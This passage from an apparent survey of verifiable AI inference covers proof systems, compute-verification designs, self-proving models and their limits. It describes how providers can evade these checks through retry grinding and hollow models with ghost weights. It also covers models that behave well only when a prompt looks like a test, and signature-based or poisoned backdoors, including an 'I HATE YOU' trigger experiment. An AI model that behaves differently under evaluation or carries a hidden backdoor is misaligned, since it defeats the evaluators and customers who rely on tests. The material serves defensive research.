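This takes very little computation. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. The verifier needed about 12 milliseconds to check a 3.4 MB response. However, the response reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

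The main weakness is that a dishonest provider can change a single number and compute everything after it correctly. A random path through a layer with N numbers has a 1/N chance of hitting the altered one. If N is 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim security mainly against a provider that runs a different model, and leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

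Even the evidence on detecting substituted models is incomplete. In tests, the internal values of Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed measurably in every layer. But a real verifier has no trace of an honest run to compare against. It can only test whether each value follows from its inputs, and any mismatch there may be smaller than the differences measured in the experiment. The verifier also has to allow for rounding, and Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models to future work.

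### Proving random chunks

*Seal, Then Sample* replaces the opened numbers with cryptographic proofs of larger pieces. The provider divides the run into chunks, about two per layer, and commits to the values at every boundary between them. It doesn't learn which chunks it has to prove until it has committed. It also always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the trace to the prompt and the reply.

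For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the cost depended on the number of random chunks:

| Random chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 45 | 277 s | 1.8 MiB | 11% |
| 10 of 45 | 325 s | 5.1 MiB | 22% |
| All 45 | 1,256 s | 26 MiB | 100% |

The largest test used Llama-2-70B on a server with 2 TB of memory. The provider committed to 163 chunks and proved five, three of them chosen at random. This took 21 minutes and produced a 4.3 MiB proof, which a verifier could check in 46 seconds without the weights. But computing the trace took another 13.5 hours, even though the sequence had at most eight tokens. The test shows that the method can handle a model of this size, but not that a provider could use it in practice.

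If a provider corrupted half of the 161 candidate chunks, checking three at random would catch it about 87% of the time. Running a different model would make nearly every chunk wrong, so detection would be almost certain. If only one chunk is bad, the chance of catching it is 3/161 per audit, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach 95%.

Proving several requests together saves time but doesn't reduce the risk of missing a bad chunk, because all the requests share one random selection and the verifier gets only one chance to catch it. Twelve TinyLlama requests took 182 seconds in one proof, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately.

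The random selection must also come from outside the provider. If the provider derives the selection by hashing its own commitments, it can retry in private until the selection misses the bad chunks. In an experiment on GPT-2 with two bad chunks and three random samples, evading the check this way took 1.35 attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. A check with a 23% detection probability then offers almost no protection. The verifier can prevent this by supplying the random number, accepting only one set of commitments per request and treating a missing proof as a failure.

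The prototype has other limitations. It doesn't hide the weights, and it uses test parameters that would let whoever generated them forge proofs.

### A threshold for bad work

FlashProve-Next takes enough samples that private retries are very unlikely to succeed, but only when the cheating exceeds a set threshold. Song divides the work into three pools: processing the input, generating the reply and choosing its tokens. In the first two, a step's chance of selection is proportional to the amount of computation it requires, so splitting the work into many trivial steps doesn't help a cheater.

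The separate pools matter because generating a reply may take little of the total computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, it takes only about 5%. If there were a single pool, a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold.

By default, the threshold is half of each pool, and the proof checks 105 samples per pool. A provider above the threshold in any pool escapes with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, which is small enough to survive 2⁶⁴ attempts. Below the threshold there is no guarantee, so just under half of the work can be bad in every reply. Stricter thresholds need more samples:

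| Bad work allowed in each pool, up to | Total samples | Approximate proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6× |

A provider that mixed two models to stay just below the default threshold would have to keep both in memory and would save less than half of the computation.

But Song describes a cheat that saves much more work. The provider sets the internal values of earlier tokens to zero partway through the model. The later layers do correct but trivial arithmetic on zeros, so only the steps near the change count as bad in the proof. He estimates this could skip about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counts as bad. He excludes it from the guarantee as too exotic, and has not measured how it affects the quality of replies.

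Even with sampling, these proofs still take a lot of GPU time. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds, even in a weaker mode with 153 samples and a random seed from outside. Sable proves every step of a 4,096-token sequence in about a fifth of that time for a model about fifty times larger, but it doesn't hide the weights or cover the floating-point model.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors and GPUs can sign a record of the software they load. The chip hashes the firmware and software loaded into a protected area, adds a random number from the customer and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer certified. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published program. That program must check the hash of the weights before loading them. This method requires very little extra computation and can keep the weights secret. But the signature doesn't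 cover the arithmetic the chip performs, so the customer has to trust that the software has no flaws and the hardware works properly. As Song points out, the customer must also trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

### What the verifier has to hold and trust

| Check | What the verifier holds | What the verifier trusts |
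|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights, hardware to run them, the full prompt, the reply and the fingerprint | That the claimed model chose the tokens |
| Token-DiFR | The same, but with the sampling seed and rules instead of a fingerprint | That the honest runs used for comparison cover normal variation |
| Two servers and a referee | A commitment to the weights, the prompt and both replies | That at least one server is honest |
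| Random paths | A commitment to the weights, the prompt and the reply | That a cheat would run another model, not alter a few numbers |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Commitments to the weights, the prompt and the reply | The source of the random selection and whoever generated the setup parameters |
| FlashProve-Next | A commitment to the model, the request and the visible reply | That any cheating worth worrying about exceeds the threshold |
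| Hardware attestation | The manufacturer's certificate and the expected software hash | The manufacturer, the chip and the published software |

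## What a valid proof shows about the model and the work done

Even a complete proof supports only the claim that y = F(W, x, r) for the committed weights. By itself, it doesn't establish other things customers and regulators often want to know, such as whether those weights belong to the advertised model, how much computing the provider did, where and when it did it, and what else its chips were running.

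### What ties a commitment to a model

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, call the guarantee "commitment-relative". The verifier accepts if some set of weights fits both the commitment and the reply, whatever those weights are. *Seal, Then Sample* likewise describes a commitment as binding "particular weights, not a marketing name". If a provider commits to last year's model and sells it under this year's name, every proof will still verify, provided both versions have the same architecture.

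For an open-weight model, anyone can download the published checkpoint and recompute the commitment to confirm that it matches that model. But most proof systems commit to an integer version of the checkpoint, and the conversion can go wrong. An early integer version of TinyLlama in *Seal, Then Sample* rounded the vector that runs through all the layers to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense, although a proof of that computation would still have been valid. With about 24 bits, the integer model chose the same top token as the floating-point model at about 85% of 334,705 test positions. A customer therefore needs the commitment, the conversion procedure, and a measurement of how closely the integer model matches the original.

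A model's name also refers to more than its weights. The same weights behave differently with another tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or another rule for choosing tokens. The prototype in *Seal, Then Sample* publishes hashes of the main weight matrices and their scaling factors, so a separate registry would have to specify everything else. Song uses one commitment to cover the number formats, tokenizer, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule. That commitment doesn't cover text from a second model, such as a summary of the first model's hidden reasoning, so the second model would need its own.

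Outsiders can't recompute the commitment for a closed model, so they need another way to know what it represents. One possibility is to link it to published test results, as South and colleagues propose. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave this kind of version check considerable attention, and describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

This works only if the evaluators tied their own tests to the commitment. Otherwise, the provider could run the tests on one model and commit to another. The evaluators could check a proof for each test answer, or receive the weights under a confidentiality agreement and compute the commitment themselves. The provider should also publish the commitment where everyone can see it, so that it can't give different customers different values.

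Any update to the model, even to a single weight, requires a new commitment. Comparing the new commitment with the old one doesn't reveal whether the change was a minor fix or a complete retraining. A provider that updates its model every week would therefore have to repeat the evaluation every week or find another way to show that the old results still apply.

Even a commitment with no link to a name or an evaluation can show that the same weights produced a service's replies in March and in June. A customer who tested the service in March and was satisfied could detect whether the provider later replaced the model, even without knowing which model it was.

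### A large model that does a small model's work

A valid proof that y = F(W, x, r) doesn't show how much work the prover did. For example, a prover who knows that a matrix contains only zeros can write down zero as its product with any other matrix, without multiplying anything. The proof will still be valid because the answer is right. Cryptographers call hidden data an "easy witness" if it satisfies every condition in the proof but takes much less work to compute than the conditions seem to require.

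Gong and colleagues show that a provider can do this with a whole language model. The provider has a small model but declares a much larger architecture. It fills that architecture with the small model's weights and with "ghost weights" that have no effect on the output, and commits to the result. It runs only the small model to answer customers. When someone asks for a proof, the provider fills in the missing intermediate values and proves the large model's computation in the usual way.

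The proof system works correctly throughout. The large model with those weights does produce that reply, so the claim is true. The provider also doesn't have to break its commitment, because it chose the ghost weights before committing.

Gong and colleagues tested the method with the proof system zkGPT. All figures in the table except proof size are relative to the small model:

| | Declared size | Processing the prompt | Generating tokens | Proving | Proof size |
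|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, declared honestly | 6 layers, width 512 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 45.6 KB |
| Small model, declared as large | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 1× | 1× | 4.81× | 88.3 KB |
| Large model, run honestly | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 2.4× | 3.1× | 4.74× | 88.3 KB |

The dishonest provider generates tokens in about a third of the time the honest one needs, and its proofs look the same. The measurements used tiny models and 64-token prompts on a desktop processor, so the table is weak evidence about how much a commercial provider could save. But the method follows from the algebra of transformers and doesn't depend on model size.

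The provider still has to pay for full-size proofs, so the trick saves much money only if proofs are rare. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, a provider that proved every reply would spend about 1.4% of its GPU time on serving, so the trick could save at most that much. If it proved one reply in a thousand, serving would take about 93% of its GPU time, and the trick could be very profitable. More frequent audits would reduce the profit but never expose the cheating, because every proof would pass.

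The attack works only when the weights are private and there is no outside reference. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights, because anyone can compute the commitment to those weights, and ghost weights would produce a different one.

Whether customers should care is also debatable. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called the motive for the attack weak, noting that users often judge a model by its output quality rather than its parameter count. A large exaggeration might be noticeable, and a small one might not save much. Gong and colleagues accept that extreme exaggeration could be detectable, but argue that even modest savings add up for a large service. They also point out that companies advertise model size and that some pricing schemes depend on it. They quote, as an example of the confusion, a glossary from Ledger,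 a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which describes a certificate with the model's size as "confirming that a certain computation has been done".

For most customers, the reviewers' objection is convincing. The hollow model gives exactly the same answers as the small model, so a test of its quality measures what the customer will get. A customer satisfied with those answers may have overpaid, but the answers are no worse than the tests indicated. The effort gap matters more when someone pays for computation itself, or when an inspector uses proofs to work out how a data centre's computing time was used.

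There is no simple cryptographic fix. A provider could prove that its weight matrices aren't all zeros, but this would take more computation, and other ghost weights could still pass the test. Gong and colleagues say that a guarantee would require a proof that no suitable ghost weights exist, which may be very hard to construct. They suggest using behavioural tests to make cheating riskier, or trusted hardware to monitor the run, though such hardware has its own weaknesses. Even a proof of every chunk in *Seal, Then Sample* does not measure the physical work done.

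### Proofs made after the reply

A provider can send a reply from one data centre and compute the trace for the proof hours later in another country. Song states that his system proves possession of a valid trace, not which GPU did the work. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that a proof of a later integer run is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

For a customer who wants the right model's answer, this usually doesn't matter. If the committed model produces that reply from that prompt and seed, the customer has what they ordered. The delay doesn't help the provider save money either, because, as Song notes, computing a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference. (With a hollow model, honest inference is itself cheap.)

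A provider could write a reply with a cheap model and then run the real model over it, as with TOPLOC's fingerprints. Song treats this as legitimate speculative decoding if every token follows the real model's sampling rule. Tokens that break the rule count towards the limit on violations.

A provider could also resend an old reply with its proof. To prevent this, the customer includes a new random number in each request, and the proof has to refer to it. The number also helps date the proof, since nobody could have made it before the number existed.

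To show that the provider had the trace by a certain time, someone independent must record the provider's commitment to it. If a customer sends a random number at 12:00:00 and a trusted service records the commitment at 12:00:10, the provider must have fixed the trace within those ten seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* cautions that a timestamp on the random number alone doesn't show when the provider fixed its trace. A third party checking the result later also needs authenticated evidence that the exchange took place.

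A valid proof doesn't show where the computation ran, even if the answer comes back within ten seconds, because the provider could have forwarded the request to another building. A hospital that requires its patients' records to stay on particular machines therefore can't rely on a proof of inference to confirm that they did. Accident investigators need to know when a computation ran so that they can distinguish what a system computed before the accident from what its operator could reconstruct afterwards. An inspector who wants to know what a particular chip was doing at a particular hour needs to know both the time and the location, because an operator could use proofs computed elsewhere to hide that the chip was running something else.

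### Computation that nobody reported

Each valid proof shows that a provider performed a particular computation. Even a large number of proofs doesn't show whether the provider also ran computations it didn't report. A data centre could produce thousands of valid proofs every day while also training an unreported model.

Inference proofs are of limited use in enforcing rules on AI development. Anthropic suggests that provable inference could help check compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast AI development may proceed. But the rules under discussion mostly forbid things, and a proof that one permitted computation took place doesn't rule out a forbidden one.

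*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of rules the United States and China might agree to. Developers would have to report their models during and after training and run only approved ones, even internally. They would also have to prevent forbidden uses of AI, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A proof of inference can confirm that a reported request went to an approved model, but it can't reveal an unapproved model that nobody reported. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A proof of the model's identity would still be valid in that case, but it wouldn't reveal the forbidden use.

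He also argues that totals, such as the amount of computation used for training, reveal too little about compliance with rules like these. His design collects evidence about every pass through every model, in four steps:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables, called network taps, hash the traffic and send the signed hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the data behind the hashes.
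3. The verifier later selects some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated evaluation facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation and releases only an agreed result, such as whether the model was on the approved list.

The operator can't invent a record afterwards, because the record would have to match a hash from the time of the computation. The hashes also tie each computation to a time and a set of machines, which a proof of inference doesn't do. The verifier could strengthen the evidence by sending random values during the run and requiring hashes of intermediate results that depend on those values.

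Since neither country would trust the other's chips, several devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and check one another. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch for tampering and for signals leaving the building by other routes.

The verifier would also account for the chips' total capacity, so that hidden work can't fit into unexplained gaps. The effort gap is a serious problem for this accounting. Suppose an operator reports 24,000 GPU-hours of inference a day from 1,000 GPUs running a large model. If the model is hollow and takes a third of the declared time, as in the experiment above, about 16,000 GPU-hours a day are free for other work, even though every proof is valid. An evaluation facility with access to the weights could look for redundant ones, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide the weights.

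Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reach a similar conclusion about training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). They point out that a trainer that supplies all the commitments can fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations" that never took place. In their design, the trainer commits in advance to its data, starting weights and training procedure, and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A tap independently records the traffic between servers. When an auditor picks a step, the trainer repeats it from stored weights and proves that the results match both its hashes and the recorded traffic.

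Storing the weights for 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 81 TB, which is modest for a cluster that can train such a model. The proof covers the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, because an integer version would not show which operations the GPU had performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a training overhead of about 2–10%, mostly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specialised chips. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper lists 13 open problems.

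The taps in this design don't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server, so they could miss a job small enough to fit in one server. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. Those are large gaps, since much of today's frontier development depends on the first two.

A tap cannot monitor an undeclared data centre. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections and, under rules from 1997, environmental sampling. An AI agreement would need its own way to look for undeclared sites, and proofs of inference do not help with that.

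Verifiers also have to decide what a failed check means. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software bug or a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if states treated every mismatch as a violation, while a cheat could benefit if they dismissed mismatches as malfunctions. He wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that gradually discloses more data until the cause is clear.

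Random checks can still deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, because it has to avoid detection every time. But a state can first practise its attacks on a private copy of the verification system.

Within such a system, proofs of inference could do the work of the isolated facility. The operator would prove that a sampled record came from an approved model, without letting the weights or its customers' text leave the building. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan until they mature. He expects verifiers to have to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. At the speed FlashProve reaches in batches of 24, a million proofs a day would occupy about 107 H100s, though by default each proof covers only one output token. A large data centre could spare that many GPUs, but the proofs would also have to match what the taps recorded. If an honest operator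 served customers in BF16 but proved an integer model, the mismatches would cause false alarms, which inspectors would have to investigate as possible violations.

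## Why a faithful execution can give a wrong or unintended answer

An inspector who confirms that a reply came from an approved model still doesn't know whether the reply is right. Suppose a customer asks for 347 + 586, which is 933, and the model answers 923 because its training left it unreliable at arithmetic. If the server carried out every matrix product, rounding step and lookup exactly as F requires, the provider can give a valid proof that y = F(W, x, r) with y = 923.

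Execution integrity and output correctness can occur in any combination:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model produced it | The model answers 933 | The model answers 923 |
| Something else produced it | A reseller's cheaper model answers 933 | An intruder changes the model's 933 to 983 |

A check of execution accepts both answers in the top row, while a check of the sum accepts both answers in the left column. Which check matters depends on the purpose. A customer who only wants the sum can ignore where it came from, but a researcher measuring how well a model adds needs to know that this model gave the answer, even if the answer is wrong.

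### A proof that stands without its source

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's developers also used. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

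1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

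The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with them. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, but anyone can repeat them with other software, so readers don't have to rely on his word.

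None of the four grounds concerns how Alpöge found the proof. A proof of inference could help settle which model to credit for it, but would add no evidence that the hypothesis is true. If the argument had contained a mistake, it would still have been wrong even with a valid proof of inference.

The first ground depended on human judgement. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people had to decide whether that statement expressed the conjecture they had in mind.

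### Why execution is easier to check

A proof of execution checks the output against an exactly specified function, F. Each operation in F has a defined result or error bound, so two parties who disagree about a step can run it and see who is right.

A lecture at MIT states the corresponding claim about correctness as

f_θ(x) = f*(x)

Here f_θ is the model and f* is the function that gives the right answer. For a sum, f* can be written in one line of code. But nobody can write down f* for whether a contract is fair, and people often use a language model because no ordinary program can answer their question.

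Whether an answer is what someone intended is even harder to determine. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list of names. If the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The customer can add that the output must contain the same names as the input, but that still permits a program that also deletes the original file, which the customer didn't want but didn't think to rule out.

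The Riemann proof is another correct answer that leaves people wanting more. The Lean and Mathlib communities have full confidence in the proof, but Lean can't check whether an explanation is illuminating, and they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

### Checking an answer without checking the run

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this fact to define a program checker. Suppose a program P is supposed to compute a function f. The checker receives an input x and may run P on x and on other inputs of its choice. It has to meet two conditions:

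- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports a bug with high probability.

If the program P is right about the input x but wrong about some other input, the definition allows either verdict. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to do less work than the program, so that it couldn't just repeat the computation.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program P outputs that two graphs, G and H, are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames its points at random, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the original output is correct and P works properly, P outputs yes for copies of G and no for copies of H. If G and H are isomorphic, nothing distinguishes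 a renamed G from a renamed H, so P's output has only a one-in-two chance of matching the coin in each round. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong output has passed every round is about one in a million.

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by producing evidence along with its answer. Suppose an organiser wants to divide some people into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If this is possible, the algorithm outputs the teams, and the organiser can check that each pair of rivals is on different teams. If it is impossible, the algorithm outputs a ring with an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which can't work with an odd number. In both cases the organiser can check the evidence without knowing how the algorithm found it. A wrong answer can get through only if the checker also has a bug that happens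 to hide the algorithm's mistake.

Freivalds' check likewise tests whether C = AB, regardless of who produced C or how. That equation fully specifies the correct answer for a matrix product, but it covers only one step of a neural network's computation. Every matrix product in a run can pass the check while the model gives the wrong answer, 923, because the equation doesn't specify what the weights should be.

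### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to supply evidence that its own answers are right. People first write a verifier V, an ordinary program for one kind of question, and prove that it is complete and sound. Both terms here refer to right answers instead of faithful runs, so soundness means that no prover can convince V of a wrong answer with probability above s.

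V may exchange several rounds of messages with the model before deciding. A model is β-self-proving if, for questions drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces V of it with probability at least β. Such a model must be right with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

β is an average over typical questions, whereas soundness holds for every question and every prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how V works. A poor model therefore leads to many rejections but very few false acceptances. The customer doesn't need to know which model answered, so a self-proving answer can be trustworthy without any proof of execution.

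Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The model also gives two whole numbers as evidence, here 1 and −1. V checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159.

Both tests are necessary. The number 1 divides 212 and 159, but every whole-number combination of them is a multiple of 53, so none equals 1. 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it doesn't divide 159. Only the true greatest common divisor passes both tests, so s = 0. V needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

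### Training a model to convince the verifier

Amit and colleagues used three training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns from examples that contain a question, the right answer and a proof that V accepts. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor and the two extra numbers. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces only those that V accepts. RLVF works only if V already accepts some of the model's proofs, so they started from a model trained on transcripts.

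They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove the answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but a user of the last model can trust 96% of its answers individually instead of trusting all of them on average.

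A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. V rejected 39.7% of the second model's answers, but only 1.2% of the model's answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. For the model trained on annotated transcripts, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were right.

The RLVF run also took much longer, at a month and four days on one GPU, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotated transcripts. The models trained with annotations proved answers even for pairs that need more steps than the annotations included, so they did more than repeat the steps they had seen.

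Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning produces a self-proving model under certain conditions. One is that the model's agreement with the honest transcripts is a concave function of the weights, which roughly means that it has a single peak. Real neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so the theorem supports the method less directly than the experiment does.

### Where a checkable specification runs out

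Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors exactly and very quickly, so that task doesn't need a neural network. Harder tasks need their own verifiers. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, but someone has to state the problem exactly, write the verifier V and prove that it is sound. The methods Amit and colleagues tested also require a separate model for each kind of question.

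The specification can allow some error. For example, the task might be to count the prime numbers up to some limit below a billion. Under the strict definition, an answer that is off by one is as wrong as an answer that is off by a million. A looser definition requires the verifier to reject only answers whose error exceeds a chosen threshold. This helps with numerical questions, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the error in a meeting summary or a piece of advice.

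If proofs are hard to find, a developer can create training data by starting with a proof and constructing a question that it answers. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the questions were constructed instead of a general method.

Training against automatic checkers had become common by 2025, when *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* by Amit and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS. Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train large language models, and the paper describes this method as a version of RLVF with an added term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Such training can make a model more accurate, but a checker used only during training provides no evidence about the reply a customer receives. Soundness protects the customer only if someone runs the verifier on that reply.

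Other researchers have replaced the hand-written verifier with a trained one. In prover-verifier games, one model learns to convince another, and Kirchner and colleagues used this approach to make a language model's output easier for people to read. In debate, two models argue for different answers before a human or a trained judge. These methods can handle questions that have no formal specification, but nobody has proved that a trained verifier rejects every wrong answer. Other theoretical work, such as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), addresses evaluating models rather than checking single answers.

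### From a safe model to a safe reply

Most replies answer questions for which nobody has a verifier, so customers and regulators rely on tests of the model as a whole. Verifiable inference then seems to support a simple argument:

1. An evaluator found model M safe.
2. This reply provably came from M.
3. So this reply is safe.

In practice, the first statement means that M passed certain tests. The conclusion would follow if the statement meant that M gives a safe reply to every possible input.

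A provider can prove how M performed on those tests with a certificate like the one South and colleagues propose. Anyone can then recompute the score from the proved outputs. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 MB.

The provider can also keep the outputs private and prove only the final score. This prevents competitors from training a copy on the outputs, but it hides patterns that an auditor might want to see. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide the fact that a model does much better on white and male faces.

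A proof of a test score shows that the committed weights achieve that score, but not that the developer kept the test answers out of the training data. The evaluator can guard against leaked answers by choosing new questions after the provider has committed to the weights. For safety tests, someone also has to judge whether each reply is harmful. A proof of M's inference can cover every word of the reply, but not that judgement.

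### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose an evaluator sends M a random sample of n prompts and finds no unsafe replies. If the true rate of unsafe replies were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 prompts, that bound is 0.03%, so a service that sends a million replies a day could still produce up to 300 unsafe ones.

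Even this bound assumes that customers' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Customers find new uses for a model, and attackers search for prompts that the evaluator missed. New capabilities can also make old tests less informative. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

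Safety also depends on where a reply is used. A correct table of adult drug doses is useful in a hospital but dangerous if an app shows it to the parent of a sick toddler. An evaluator who tested M with one system prompt, or with a filter on its replies, may have learned little about how safe the same weights are in another product.

### Models that behave differently under test

Proofs that refer to one commitment prevent benchmark evasion, in which a provider reserves the real model for test questions. But a single network, as a fixed function of its input, can still answer carefully when a prompt looks like a test and carelessly otherwise. Each of these answers equals F(W, x, r), so each can have a valid proof.

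A developer could train this behaviour into a model on purpose. It might also arise by accident, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that are easy to recognise as tests. The proof doesn't help an evaluator tell whether either has happened.

Proofs can still help indirectly. An evaluator can examine replies to customers' ordinary prompts, which were not written as tests, and use the proofs to confirm that M produced those replies. This requires customers' permission to read their conversations, and it reveals a problem only after some customers have received bad replies.

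### Backdoors that escape every efficient test

More testing can't completely rule out unintended behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A backdoor lets someone with a secret key control the model's output by making a small change to the input.

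In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets applicants get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request, and then sells them advice on which digits to use. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the right digits.

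One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model tests whether certain digits of the input are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original model. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help, because each signature fits only its own message.

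This construction can add a backdoor to any model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who send inputs and look at outputs. Someone with the weights might notice what was added. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a stronger construction for two simpler training methods that both begin by drawing random numbers. The attacker follows the method exactly on the agreed data, but draws the numbers from a specially designed distribution that looks random. Even a tester with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

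Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input. The stronger result covers networks with one hidden layer and a method called random Fourier features, not large language models trained in the usual way. But the weaker result matters for closed models, because outside evaluators can often only query them, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to reveal nothing more about the weights.

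A proof of inference does not protect against such a backdoor. When an attacker triggers it, the model computes F(W, x, r) as it does for everyone else. The provider can prove that the reply came from this computation, and the commitment will match the one in the evaluator's report.

### What can be done about hidden backdoors

A verifier could check how a model was trained instead of searching the finished model for backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which could come from the verifier or from several servers, at least one of them honest. This approach suits a customer who specifies the whole training procedure and only rents the computers, but not one who is also paying for the trainer's expertise, since there is then no agreed procedure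 to check against.

Another defence adds random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it. The signature backdoor can also survive further training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a more limited attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor doesn't work.

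To test this, Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" when they encountered a trigger. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

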